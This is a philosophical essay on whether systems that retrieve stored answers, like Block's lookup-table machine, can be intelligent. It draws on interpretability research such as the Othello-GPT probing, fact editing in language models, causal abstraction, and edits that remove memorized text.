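A compact system isn't intelligent unless it also replies sensibly. ELIZA fits into 200 lines, but a suspicious judge can tell within a few minutes that it is a program. ELIZA is not a counterexample to Dennett's or Shieber's definition, since both require sensible replies to anything. It is a bigger problem for Choi, whose ratio doesn't include correctness. An even simpler program types back whatever the judge types. Its length is fixed, but it has an unlimited number of independent outputs. Choi could say that the program knows how to copy, which seems fair, but then a system can know a domain in this sense without having any thoughts.

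In 2023 the writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. JPEG is an image format that saves space by discarding fine detail that people hardly notice. A JPEG of a page is a much smaller copy of the original, but nobody would say it understands the page. Some errors by language models look like blur. For instance, when researchers heavily compressed the lookup tables in DeepSeek's model, it named the wrong author for *The Pianoplayers*.

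The JPEG comparison works less well for data that follow a rule. The shortest way to store a long list of sums is a program that adds, and this program also gives sums that are missing from the list, whereas compressing a photo as a JPEG doesn't reveal what was outside the frame. So calling a model a compressed copy of its training data leaves open whether it stores approximate answers or has learned to compute them.

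The hardest cases are compact systems that do reply sensibly to everything. Block imagines a computer that starts with the position, velocity and charge of every elementary particle in your body. It calculates how they would move when light from the screen reaches your eyes, then types whatever your fingers would have typed. Because it keeps solving the same equations, it needs no more equipment for a decade than for an hour. Block says that the computer is arguably not intelligent, because when you do philosophy, it only computes the paths of particles to imitate you. He says the same of a computer that simulates your neurons, and of one that uses a theory of your psychology to deduce what you would say.

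To support this, Block replaces the last computer with a tiny person who speaks only Chinese and has a manual describing your mind. Someone asks your robot double, in English, who its favorite philosopher is. The tiny person receives a description of the sounds, deduces from the manual that you would make the noise "Heraclitus", and has the robot make it. The tiny person understands neither the question nor the answer, and Block asks why we should think anything else in the robot does.

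One reply is that, for some processes, a simulation is a real instance of the process. A computer that simulated every particle in a pocket calculator would really add 36 and 59 to get 95, though in a very roundabout way. But a simulated storm produces no real rain. If thinking is more like adding than like raining, the simulator thinks. Block admits that intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate and calls this part of his argument incomplete. Shieber finds it hard to distinguish Block's claim from John Searle's view that no system can think just by manipulating symbols, a view Block rejects. Shieber reports that Block told him in 2002 that the claim goes too far, though its hedges may make it literally true.

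The simulator is therefore not a clear case of a compact system that converses perfectly without intelligence, but it doesn't help the proposal much either. A human body contains roughly 10^29 elementary particles, so at 1,000 bits per particle the simulator needs 10^32 bits. It still passes Shieber's test easily, since the logarithm of that number is only about 106 bits, or 21 words. But it uses a billion billion times as much storage as the brain it imitates, so if it thinks, it must share something with the brain other than compactness.

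## Causal structure as the missing criterion

Block argued that his machine lacks "richness" of information processing. He guessed that this richness has something to do with applying abstract principles of problem solving and learning, and wished he could say more.

Other philosophers have made proposals about causal structure, which is how a system's internal states depend on one another and on the input. Two systems can give the same answers to every question and still differ in causal structure.

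### A language of a hundred sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans imagined a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates. For example, the name *a* stands for John and the predicate *F* means "is bald", so *a* together with *F* means that John is bald. Combining every name with every predicate gives 100 sentences.

Suppose one speaker has learned the meaning of each sentence separately, as a tourist learns phrases from a phrase book, and another has learned the 20 words and how to combine them. Both understand all 100 sentences, so you can't tell them apart by asking questions in the language. But if the phrase-book speaker forgets one entry, she loses one sentence, whereas the second speaker loses ten if she forgets one word. If the second speaker forgets *a*, the name for John, she no longer understands any sentence about him. Learning a new name also gives her ten new sentences at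 once, while the phrase-book speaker has to learn ten more entries.

Block's tree-searching machine falls between the two speakers, because it stores each shared beginning once. If sentences start with the name, its tree for this language has ten branches, one for each name, and each branch has ten twigs of its own. The table gives the number of deletions it takes to remove every sentence that contains a particular word:

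| Word to remove | 100 separate entries | 20 reusable entries | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name *a* | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| The predicate *F* | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The tree therefore looks systematic about names only because it branches on names first. Baldness appears on ten twigs, so no single cut removes it. Even the branch for *a* holds no information about John apart from its ten twigs, and if *a* came to stand for Jack instead, someone would have to rewrite all ten. Similarly, in Block's conversation tree, cutting the branch where the aunt first mentions her nephew removes everything that could follow, but he also comes up in countless conversations that begin differently, each with its own entries about him.

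The small number of reusable entries doesn't make the difference. The second speaker could use her 20 entries to write out all 100 sentences with their meanings, then forget the entries and rely on the list. The list would still have a short description, but if a line went missing, she would now lose only one sentence.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower

The philosopher Martin Davies developed this idea into a condition called causal systematicity. It applies to a group of inputs and outputs that share a pattern, such as all the sentences about John. A system is causally systematic with respect to that pattern if one component helps to produce every output in the group. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies the condition to language models and adds that the component should not be involved in other cases. This addition matters for Blockhead because its string-comparison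 routine contributes to every reply. The routine contributes in the same way to replies about John and replies about the weather, so it doesn't correspond to any pattern among them.

Davies proposed his condition as part of an account of tacit knowledge, in which a rule guides a system's behavior without being stored in any readable form. He also required that the inputs and outputs mean something, and that inputs with the same meaning share a property that activates the common component. He thought neural networks fail this last requirement. A network may represent "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", in which case the two phrases share no pattern of activity. Budding replies that the patterns don't have to be identical. Language models give similar words similar vectors, and that similarity may be enough to send two inputs down the same path.

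As evidence, Budding cites 2022 experiments in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited facts in language models. They looked for the feed-forward layers that contribute most to an answer such as "Paris", then changed the weights in one layer so that the key for the Eiffel Tower produced a different value. After an edit that moved the tower to Berlin, the model responded to other prompts as if the tower stood there, for example by describing passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way. The edits usually carried over to rewordings of the question and left most unrelated facts alone, though neither result was perfect.

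Block's tree has no such place to edit. The tower's location appears separately in every conversation where it might come up, so the programmers would have to rewrite an astronomical number of replies. The experiment counts strongly against a table with a separate entry for each question, but it is weaker evidence about where the model normally stores the fact. Budding notes that Peter Hase and colleagues later got equally good results by editing layers that the search had not picked out. An edit may sometimes override the stored fact from elsewhere instead of replacing it. Even so, many differently worded questions must pass through some shared process, or a single change could not affect them all.

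The model still didn't work out where the Eiffel Tower is. It stores the answer and uses it for many questions. Davies's condition can distinguish this from storing a separate reply for each question, but it doesn't distinguish retrieving an answer from calculating one.

### A tree that stays the same

David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson look at how a system changes over time. Their textbook chapter *Four Challenges to Functionalism* describes a man called Jones and his Blockhead twin. A chip inside the twin contains a tree of everything that could affect Jones's body over 150 years and what he would do in each case. The twin acts exactly as Jones would, but Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson agree with Block that it doesn't think.

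Each point in the tree is a node, and the active node is the one the machine is using now. When something happens to the twin, a different node becomes active and nothing else changes. The responses at the new node have been there since the chip was made, and nothing that has happened to the twin since then has shaped them. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson compare this to a recipe for roast duck that ends by sending the cook to another recipe for the sauce. The duck recipe determines which page the cook turns to but doesn't affect what is on that page.

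They argue that thinking requires later states to depend much more on earlier ones. What Jones thinks on Tuesday depends on what he thought on Monday and on what has happened since. If he believes that the shop closes at noon on Wednesdays, and then learns that today is Wednesday, the two beliefs together tend to produce a third, that the shop closes at noon today. This dependence is part of what makes them beliefs. A thought must also have the right kind of cause to be a sign of its owner's intelligence. If a brain scientist used a probe to put the key step of a famous proof into your head, you would not show intelligence by announcing the proof.

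The diagnosis seems right about Blockhead, but it may apply to too many other systems. A computer program usually stays the same while it runs, and so do the weights of a language model. A machine that adds by following six fixed rules has all six before it receives the first digit. If fixed rules were the problem, none of these systems could calculate anything. The difference must lie in the states that do change and what they can affect. A program that saves the judge's name changes the contents of one memory slot, and the new contents combine with other information to influence many later replies. In the tree, only the position changes, and the programmers have already combined all the information for each position.

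### States with parts

David Chalmers gives a more exact account of the difference. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, starts from a finite-state automaton, an abstract machine whose state is a single label such as S₁ or S₂. A rule says which state and output follow from each combination of state and input. He contrasts it with a combinatorial-state automaton, whose state is a list of parts:

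[S¹, S², …, Sⁿ]

Each part has its own possible values and its own rule for how its value changes, which can depend on the input and on the other parts. A physical system carries out such a computation only if separate parts of it affect one another as the rules require, and would also do so in situations that never arise.

Block's tree-searching machine has a single label for its state, its position in the tree. The position could be written as a list of the remarks that led to it, but these apparent parts don't interact. The judge's opening remark stays on the list unchanged, and together the remarks only pick out the next reply.

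They also pick it out very inefficiently. A part that depends on three others, each with ten possible values, needs a rule with 1,000 cases. The machine's last reply depends on all the judge's remarks at once, so its rule is Block's table itself, with a case for each of the 10^750 paths through the tree.

Brown objects in *Combinatorial-State Automata and Models of Computation* that Chalmers's automata can perform any computation in a single step. A rule may depend on the whole state at once, so one rule could contain the entire lookup table, and requiring a system to have parts is not enough to exclude Blockhead. Chalmers mentions that in many systems each part depends on only a few others, as a square on a Turing machine's tape does. To exclude the table, the criterion has to require something like this limit on dependence.

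### Four conditions for representation

Yetman approaches the question through representation, which many cognitive scientists regard as the basis of human thought. He proposes four conditions that are together enough for an internal state R of a system to represent a feature z:

1. R carries information about z.
2. The system can use that information.
3. Using it enables the system to behave robustly in matters that concern z.
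4. R plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behavior.

"Robustly" means that the behavior would continue despite small changes in the circumstances. A paper map of Toronto meets the conditions when someone uses it to find her way. The map also carries information about the ink its printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the ink, because she doesn't use the map for anything to do with ink. Yetman leaves open whether a state could represent something without meeting all four conditions.

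He measures information by how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

H(z) is the uncertainty about z in bits, and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know R. Suppose z is whether the aunt has mentioned her nephew, and both answers are equally likely, so H(z) is 1 bit. If R is the machine's position in the tree, then R determines z, so H(z | R) is zero and the position carries the full bit of information about z.

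It is harder than one might expect to show that Blockhead fails the other conditions. Its replies depend on whether the nephew has come up, because its position depends on that. If R could be the state of being at any one of the positions that follow a mention of the nephew, Blockhead would seem to represent that she has mentioned him. The natural answer is that these positions form a single state only in our description, since they have nothing in common inside the machine that affects the replies. Yetman's reason for talking about representations supports this answer, since he values them for giving one explanation of behavior in many circumstances instead of many separate ones. But the four conditions exclude Blockhead only if we add a limit on what may count as a single state.

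Some states in language models seem to be unified in the required way. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes a feature that researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, descriptions that don't name it, and pictures of it. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the bridge. The experiment shows that one internal change can affect conversations on any topic, which would be impossible in a tree. But setting a feature that high forces the network into an abnormal state, so we can't tell from this experiment how the model uses the feature in an ordinary conversation.

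### A network that plays Othello

Researchers have applied these ideas most thoroughly to a network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's color, and the trapped discs then change color. The legal moves therefore depend on the whole board, and a single move can change many squares.

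In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only to predict the next move in lists of moves from about 20 million random legal games of Othello. Each of the 60 squares that start empty was a token. The training data included no boards and no explicit information about the two colors or which squares were neighbors. After training, the network's first choice was illegal about 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network.

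To find out whether the network had just memorized games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. This removed about a quarter of the game tree. On the missing games, only about 0.02% of the network's choices were illegal. A table of complete move sequences like Block's would have had no entry for any of these games. The result doesn't rule out nearest-neighbor retrieval, but a program that copied moves from similar games would need some way to identify which differences matter, because one disc of the wrong color can make a move illegal.

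Next, the researchers trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Probes that could only compute weighted sums of activations were wrong about a fifth of the time. Slightly more powerful probes, each a small neural network, were wrong only 1.7% of the time. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe was wrong for about a quarter of the squares.

A position in a game tree also determines the whole board, because it fixes every move so far. But if the positions had arbitrary labels, training a probe on some labels would not help it read the board from a new one. The probes succeeded on new games, which indicates that Othello-GPT uses a similar code for a square in many different games. They did poorly on the untrained network, so they were probably not just working out the board from a record of the moves.

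The probes did not show whether the network uses its record of the board. Millière and Buckner describe an account of causation in which one thing directly causes another if changing the first, while holding everything else fixed, would change the second. Li and colleagues therefore edited the record of the board by adjusting the network's activations until the probe indicated a different color for one square, then let the network continue.

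For example, suppose it is Black's turn, and a row contains an empty square, then a white disc, then a black disc. Black can play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If an edit to the network's board code turns the white disc black, the move no longer traps anything in that row, so it is illegal unless it traps a disc in another direction. A network that uses its board code should stop predicting the move when the edit makes it illegal.

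The researchers made 1,000 such edits and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions differed from the legal moves by about 2.7 moves on average without the edits and about 0.1 with them. Half of the tests used boards that no legal game could produce, and the edits worked just as well on those.

These impossible boards are the best evidence against a table. Moving Blockhead to another position in its tree makes it give the replies stored there. But each position corresponds to a sequence of legal moves, so the tree has no position for a board that no such sequence can reach. Othello-GPT had no game to retrieve for these boards, yet it predicted the right moves. It must have been combining information about separate squares, as Chalmers's condition requires.

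In the same year Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found why the simplest probes had done badly. The network encodes discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. This makes sense for a network that predicts moves for both sides, since the same rules then apply at every turn. With these labels, simple probes were almost always right. The researchers could also change a disc's owner in the network's representation by adding or subtracting a single vector, and the network's predictions changed accordingly.

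In 2024 a team that included Adam Karvonen reported that the network works out the board using many partial rules, each about a small area. One rule is roughly that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then certain discs in that row now belong to the player who moved. Together, these rules produce a board that is nearly always correct.

This finding doesn't make Othello-GPT a lookup table, though it will disappoint anyone who expected a single procedure for trapping discs, applied the same way all over the board. The rule about A4 applies in every game where those squares are in that condition, however the players got there, so damaging it should affect a whole class of games, much as removing one arithmetic heuristic affected a class of sums. And although many rules contribute to the code for a square, the later layers can use that code regardless of which rules produced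 it.

### Matching a network with an algorithm

The Othello experiments checked one kind of internal information at a time. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed causal abstraction, a general method for testing whether a network carries out a whole algorithm. The researcher lists the algorithm's intermediate results, proposes which part of the network corresponds to each, and checks whether changing that part affects the network's output in the same way that changing the result affects the algorithm's output.

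One algorithm for adding three digits adds the first two, then adds the third to that intermediate sum. A researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, where the intermediate sum is 3, and on 4, 5 and 6, where it is 9. The researcher then repeats the first run, but replaces the value of the part thought to hold the intermediate sum with its value from the second run. Making the same change in the algorithm gives 9 + 3 = 12, so the network passes if it also outputs 12. The researcher repeats the experiment with many pairs of inputs and reports how often the network's output matches the algorithm's.

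This is activation patching with a precise prediction. It easily detects a table that takes in all three digits at once and retrieves the total, because the table has no intermediate result to swap, and swapping the final answer gives 15.

A tree, however, passes this test. Suppose it reads one digit at a time, so that after 4 and 5 it is at a position reached only by that pair, with ten stored totals below it. If we swap in this position and then give the machine a 3, it reaches the total for 4, 5 and 3, which is 12. The same holds for every other pair of inputs. We only have to say that the position for 4 and 5 stands for 9, as do the positions for the nine other pairs with that sum. By this test the tree adds the first two digits and then adds the third, although it only follows branches to a stored total.

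Evans's kind of damage reveals the difference. Deleting the position for 4 and 5 destroys ten totals, but the tree still gives the correct total for 3 + 6 + 3. In a network with a single code for 9, damage to that code would affect 100 sums, ten for each of the ten pairs that add up to 9. The swapping test doesn't detect this difference because the researcher grouped the positions by hand.

### When everything matches

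Geiger's definition doesn't limit how complicated the correspondence between network and algorithm may be. In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that if any correspondence is allowed, almost any network can be matched with any algorithm for its task, under fairly mild assumptions. They also demonstrated this on randomly initialized language models. These untrained models couldn't complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". With a flexible enough correspondence, they still matched perfectly with an algorithm that could.

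Philosophers had met a similar problem decades earlier, when Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that an ordinary rock carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. Suppose a machine with no input alternates between states A and B every minute for seven minutes. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can call all its states during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes A, and all its states during the other minutes B. The rock then goes through the same sequence as the machine: A, B, A, B, A, B, A.

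Chalmers replies that the rock only happened to go through these states. To carry out the computation, the rock would have to go from state A to state B whenever it was in A, even if someone had kicked it or the sun had come out. But he then shows that a small addition is enough to meet this requirement. If a system records every input it receives and has a dial that stays wherever someone sets it, one can match it with any finite-state automaton that gives the same outputs. For example, a device that prints 0 whatever number one types would, with a record and a dial, also count as a device that checks whether the number is prime and then prints 0 in either case. Chalmers points out that a giant lookup table may qualify in the same way.

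Blockhead needs no extra parts for this trick, because its position in the tree already records everything the judge has typed. Neural networks often come close to having such a record too. One of the assumptions in Sutter's proof is that different inputs still produce different activations at every layer. In both cases the system only has to keep the inputs distinct, and the person who sets up the correspondence supplies everything else.

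Chalmers's requirement of separate parts makes such tricks much harder. To fake an automaton with three parts, each part would have to record the contents of all three at every step. The records would triple in length at each step, reaching about 5 × 10^47 times their original length after 100 steps. No physical system could sustain this growth for long. But Block can't dismiss a case for being physically impossible, since his own machine is too. Chalmers also thinks that these enormous fakes don't really carry out the computation. He suggests requiring one uniform mechanism behind each kind of step, but leaves open how to define this requirement precisely.

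### Which correspondences to allow

Most researchers restrict the correspondence to simple mathematical operations, usually linear ones, which only add up multiples of the activations. This blocks the trivial matches, but it needs a justification, because no one has shown that a real mechanism has to use a linear code. If Li and colleagues had accepted only linear codes for black and white, they would have concluded that Othello-GPT had no good record of the board, when in fact it had a linear one under labels nobody had yet thought of.

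Chalmers requires each part of the state to occupy its own region of the system. This is too strict for neural networks, where superposition lets many features share the same neurons. He anticipates a similar problem with computers, which may move a variable's contents around in memory, so he allows that some looser form of independence might be enough.

A better way to judge a correspondence is by how much of the calculation it already contains. For the tree that adds three digits, it has to list 100 positions and the sum each one stands for. This list is an addition table, so whoever writes it has already done the first step of the calculation. If a network represents each sum by its own direction, the correspondence only has to match directions to sums, and a researcher can find it from some pairs of digits and test it on others.

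This suggests two tests. The correspondence should work for inputs that the researcher didn't use to find it, and it should fail on an untrained network. The second test is necessary because a flexible correspondence may learn the algorithm itself and then work for new inputs too. Li's probes passed both tests. Sutter and colleagues deliberately found correspondences that work on random networks, so those correspondences fail the second test.

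If a simple correspondence passes with these safeguards in place, that is good evidence that the structure belongs to the network. A failure is much weaker evidence that the network is a lookup table, because the network may use a code nobody has thought to look for.

### Is it enough?

Reusable parts that affect one another are not enough for intelligence. A device with 20 entries and a rule for combining them could handle Evans's language, and a pocket calculator has many interacting parts, but neither thinks. Othello-GPT keeps track of a board but can do nothing else.

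*A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers, 2012) defends a more demanding claim, that anything whose parts interact in the same detailed pattern as a brain's would have the same mental properties, apart from those that depend on its surroundings. Chalmers calls this pattern the system's causal topology. On his view, if someone replaced a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that did the same job, the person would go on believing and learning as before. Flying, by contrast, depends on more than internal organization, since an airplane keeps the same organization when it is on the ground.

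If Chalmers is right, the causal structure of a human brain is sufficient for intelligence. A faithful simulation of a brain would then be intelligent, which Block doubts in the case of his particle simulator. But Chalmers's view doesn't establish which simpler structures would also be sufficient. A language model doesn't have the topology of a human brain, so we can't conclude from this view whether it is intelligent.

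The case that some such structure is necessary is better, though Blockhead alone can't prove it, because the machine lacks several things at once. It has no reusable parts, but it also never learns anything, and that may be the real problem, since Block mentioned learning when he tried to explain richness.

Two cases suggest that Blockhead's inability to learn isn't what keeps it from thinking. If Blockhead could replace a stored reply whenever a judge complained about it, it would be able to learn, but each correction would improve only one reply at one point in the tree. The machine would seem no closer to thinking. Some people with severe amnesia can't form lasting new memories, yet they can follow a conversation and make sensible remarks about what someone has just told them. They can still use one piece of information to answer many different questions, which Blockhead never could.

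Someone who agrees with McDermott that turning an intelligent program into a table preserves its intelligence will deny that intelligence requires reusable parts, since the table has none. But if the table seems less intelligent than the program, the loss of those parts is a plausible reason. Changing the program's belief about the name of Aunt Bertha's husband would change every reply that mentions him, whereas in the table someone would have to change each of those replies separately.

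## Judging a network that mixes the three kinds of mechanism

Block says that his machine's behavior isn't intelligent, that its capacity to respond sensibly doesn't amount to intelligence, and that the machine itself has the intelligence of a toaster. He can move from one claim to another because the machine produces every reply in the same way. A neural network may retrieve one answer and work out the next, so anyone who asks whether it is intelligent has to say whether they mean one answer, one capacity or the whole network.

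In one of his own examples, Block judges the replies separately from the system that produces them. He imagines a person of very low ability who has a photographic memory, like the mnemonist studied by the psychologist Alexander Luria. A team of brilliant philosophers supplies strings to memorize, and the person recites them in what looks like a brilliant conversation. The replies show no more philosophical ability than Blockhead's do. But Block adds in a footnote that someone who wants to seem clever, and thinks memorizing strings will help, has at least some thought and so is intelligent in the relevant sense. The person converses by the same method as Blockhead, so the difference between them lies in what else goes on in the person's head.

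### A poem, a subtraction and a surname

Suppose a language model recites a famous poem, subtracts 68 from 226, and supplies "Torrin" after "Velda" because the made-up name "Velda Torrin" appeared earlier in the text. It retrieves the poem from storage. It subtracts by combining partial rules, each of which makes some answers more likely. It completes the name with an induction head, a small circuit that Nelson Elhage and colleagues described in 2021.

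An induction head copies in two steps. When the name "Velda Torrin" first appears, one attention head marks "Torrin" as the token that came after "Velda". When "Velda" appears again, a second head in a later layer searches the text for a token with that mark and makes the model more likely to output it. Neither step depends on what the tokens are, so the circuit works equally well for "Harry Potter" and for random strings.

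If we judge each answer separately, the model worked out 158 but not the words of the poem. It produced "Torrin" by copying, the most general method of the three, but that answer seems to involve the least thought, since a photocopier can also copy anything. So the generality of a method is a poor measure of the intelligence behind an answer.

How we judge a capacity also depends on what the model would do with other inputs. The model might have stored 226 − 68 = 158 from a worksheet. It would then be looking up this one answer, but its capacity to subtract would still depend on the rules. Reciting poems, however, is retrieval in people as well as in models. Nobody can work out what a poet wrote, so using lookup is not a defect in that capacity.

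The question for the whole system is whether it has any thought or reason. People don't lose the ability to think when they recite a poem from memory, so examples of lookup can't show that a system has no thought or reason unless they cover everything it does, as they do for Blockhead. Finding one general procedure doesn't show that the system thinks or reasons either, because a pocket calculator has one too.

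### Ranking the mechanisms

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz recommend judging a model task by task. They say understanding consists in grasping connections, and they rank three kinds by mechanism. A model has conceptual understanding of the Golden Gate Bridge if a single internal feature connects the many ways of describing or showing it. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it connects features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan plays basketball, or tracks a changing situation, as Othello-GPT does with its board. It has principled understanding if it connects many facts through a rule that generates them. Their main example of this third kind is the network that adds by rotating around circles.

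The induction head doesn't reach the third level because it connects no facts, and a poem that a model has stored word for word falls below all three levels. But a stored fact can belong to the second level. The model hasn't worked out which sport Jordan plays, but the stored link joins two features that the model also uses for other purposes, so the link can help with questions worded in many ways. A stored sentence helps only when the text begins much as that sentence does. This seems a good reason to rank the two kinds of storage differently.

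The ranking applies better to capacities than to whole systems. The addition network reaches the highest level even though it can only add modulo 113. Beckmann and Queloz call its understanding crystallized, because training has fixed it in the weights. They contrast this with fluid understanding, the ability to discover a new principle for an unfamiliar kind of problem. Fluid understanding seems closer to the richness that Block thought his machine lacked.

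They also hold that higher mechanisms don't replace lower ones, and that a large model contains mechanisms that differ greatly in sophistication and mostly work separately. Several of them can contribute to one answer. When a version of Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" and makes every sport more likely. Another responds to the name and makes basketball more likely. So even a one-word answer may have no single mechanism to judge.

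In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) ask whether language models have beliefs and desires. They consider the objection that a model only memorizes a great deal of text and uses shallow heuristics to apply it to new questions. They reply that whether this would rule out representing the world depends on what representation requires. If an internal state only has to carry information, memorization is compatible with representation, much as a diary entry carries information about the day it was written. If representation requires a robust model of the world or the ability to reason about it, memorization may rule it out.

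Goldstein and Levinstein then argue that the models do more than memorize, and cite the addition network and Othello-GPT. These examples show that transformers can learn to generalize, but both are small networks that researchers trained on a single task, so they don't show how ChatGPT arrived at any particular answer. The conditional part of the argument is more useful here, because it means that "the model memorized it" doesn't settle whether the model represents anything. (They are less confident about desires, because it is unclear whether a model's behavior is stable enough to count as pursuing goals.)

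### Why behavior doesn't settle the matter

In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck, then at Microsoft, and his colleagues argued that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of general intelligence. They had given it unusual tasks that drew on psychological research, partly to rule out memorized answers. The philosopher Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, objects that psychologists' tests depend on background knowledge. When a child passes one, we already know that the child's brain is much like an adult's, so thinking is the best explanation. We have no such knowledge about a language model, which has also read a large part of the internet.

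Grzankowski compares the models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. Hans was responding to unintentional cues from the people around him. Investigators discovered this with more behavioral tests, for example by having someone who didn't know the answer ask the question. Better behavioral tests can therefore expose some tricks, but they can't expose Blockhead, because it has a sensible reply to every question.

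He therefore prefers to look at the process inside. One of his examples is a circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small, a language model with about 117 million parameters. When a sentence mentions a trip to the shops by John and Mary and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model completes it with "Mary". The circuit finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining one. Grzankowski calls this "a dumb process". A competent speaker might instead use the fact that John is the giver and that people don't usually give things to themselves.

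The weakness is clearer in "John and Mary both applied, but only John was qualified, so the manager gave the job to", where the same steps would discard John and output Mary. A real model may have other circuits that prevent this mistake, but these three steps don't depend on who is giving what to whom.

He thinks Othello-GPT does much more than look up answers, provided that its board code influences its moves because of what the code represents. This condition comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that an internal state represents something if it reliably indicates that thing and the system came to use the state for that reason. An engineer can arrange this in a thermostat, but training can do it without anyone designing the state. Training could have preserved Othello-GPT's board code because information about the board helped predict moves.

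Grzankowski admits that he can't give necessary and sufficient conditions for intelligence. His method depends on judging which ways of doing a task are intelligent. That judgment is easy enough for the sentence about milk, where one process uses the meaning of "gave" and the other doesn't, but it would be harder for a bag of arithmetic rules. His verdict also applies only to how GPT-2 Small completes such sentences.

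### What a model relies on in ordinary use

A skeptic can accept all these findings and still be unimpressed. Researchers found the best circuits by looking for them, often in networks they had trained for the purpose. The skeptic may say that we should judge a network by the mechanisms that produce its everyday replies. Many of these replies need only stock phrases and familiar facts, which simple mechanisms may be enough to produce.

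There is evidence that a network can contain a good mechanism that doesn't determine its answer. Beckmann and Queloz mention studies of syllogisms, arguments in which a conclusion follows from two premises. Researchers found a circuit that handles the logical form correctly, but other mechanisms, which respond to the content, can override it. The models are more likely to accept a valid argument about apples being fruits than an equally valid one about apples being institutions. In the last few moves of a game, Othello-GPT also seems to rely less on its record of the board, perhaps because simpler rules are good enough by then.

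The skeptic is right about individual answers. If other mechanisms outweighed the logic circuit, the answer didn't come from logic, and finding the circuit gives us little reason to trust the model's next answer. But this doesn't show that the system as a whole has no thought. People think, even though they also get through a lot of small talk out of habit and tend to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true.

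Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can notice a shortcut and override it, whereas language models seem to lack any central control. This difference holds for a model that answers immediately, but it is less clear for one that reasons in writing, since it can reread a step and reject it.

### Removing what few inputs use

The skeptic's claim would be easier to assess if someone could remove the memorized material from a model and see what was left. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried something close to this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They measured how sharply a model's loss rises when its weights change in different directions. For a single memorized passage, the loss rises very sharply in some directions, because a small change ruins the recitation. But these directions differ from passage to passage, so when the curvature is averaged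 over many texts, the directions that matter for only a few passages look almost flat, while those that many texts share remain curved.

The researchers divided each weight matrix W into components:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ

Here vⱼ is a pattern in the input to the layer, uᵢ is a pattern in its output, and Cᵢⱼ is how strongly the matrix connects them. They estimated the curvature of each component as the product λᵢμⱼ, where μⱼ measures how strongly the input pattern occurs on average and λᵢ measures how sensitive the loss is to the output pattern. They kept enough of the components with the largest products to make up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They did this only in the feed-forward blocks of layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, a 32-layer language model.

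They had collected passages that the model could recite. Given 64 tokens of one of these, the original model almost always produced the next 48 exactly. After the edit it did so for only 3.4% of them. It could still complete 16.1% of a separate set of famous quotations. Other abilities suffered much less:

| Kind of task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |
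| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts without a source | 74–86% |
| Answering from a text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The edited model did slightly better than the original on some reasoning tasks. Its accuracy on facts fell most for the rarer ones. Accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on very common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points.

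On one word problem, the edited model could still plan the solution and got only the final sum wrong. In the problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model worked through it in the same words as the original and correctly got 80 and 160, but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Not all its answers were so close to the original's.

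The edit removes components that few texts use, and few texts require exact sums, so it could have removed a precise circuit for adding. The result therefore doesn't show that the model had memorized about a third of its arithmetic. Merullo and colleagues make this point themselves and leave open whether the arithmetic depended on memorized answers, narrow rules or something more sophisticated.

The results count against the idea that the model reasons by reciting. If its answers to logic problems were stored passages like the ones it lost, it should have lost most of those answers too. But the skeptic could still say that the model reasons with widely useful heuristics, which could survive the edit because the model uses them on many texts.

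An experiment with images gives clearer evidence of two mechanisms in one network. The same researchers trained an image-recognition network with random labels on 10% of its training pictures. For those pictures, the network gave the random label 81.6% of the time and the true one 10.5%. After a similar edit, it gave the random label 3.5% of the time and the true one 66.5%. So for many of these pictures, the network had stored the wrong label but could also recognize what the picture showed, an ability that could not be inferred from its original answers.

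### How people come to know that 3 × 8 is 24

People often work out an answer at first and later look it up in memory. *Testing the Specificity of Predictors of Reading, Spelling and Maths* describes how children first calculate 3 × 8 step by step, then recall 24 directly once they have met the problem often enough.

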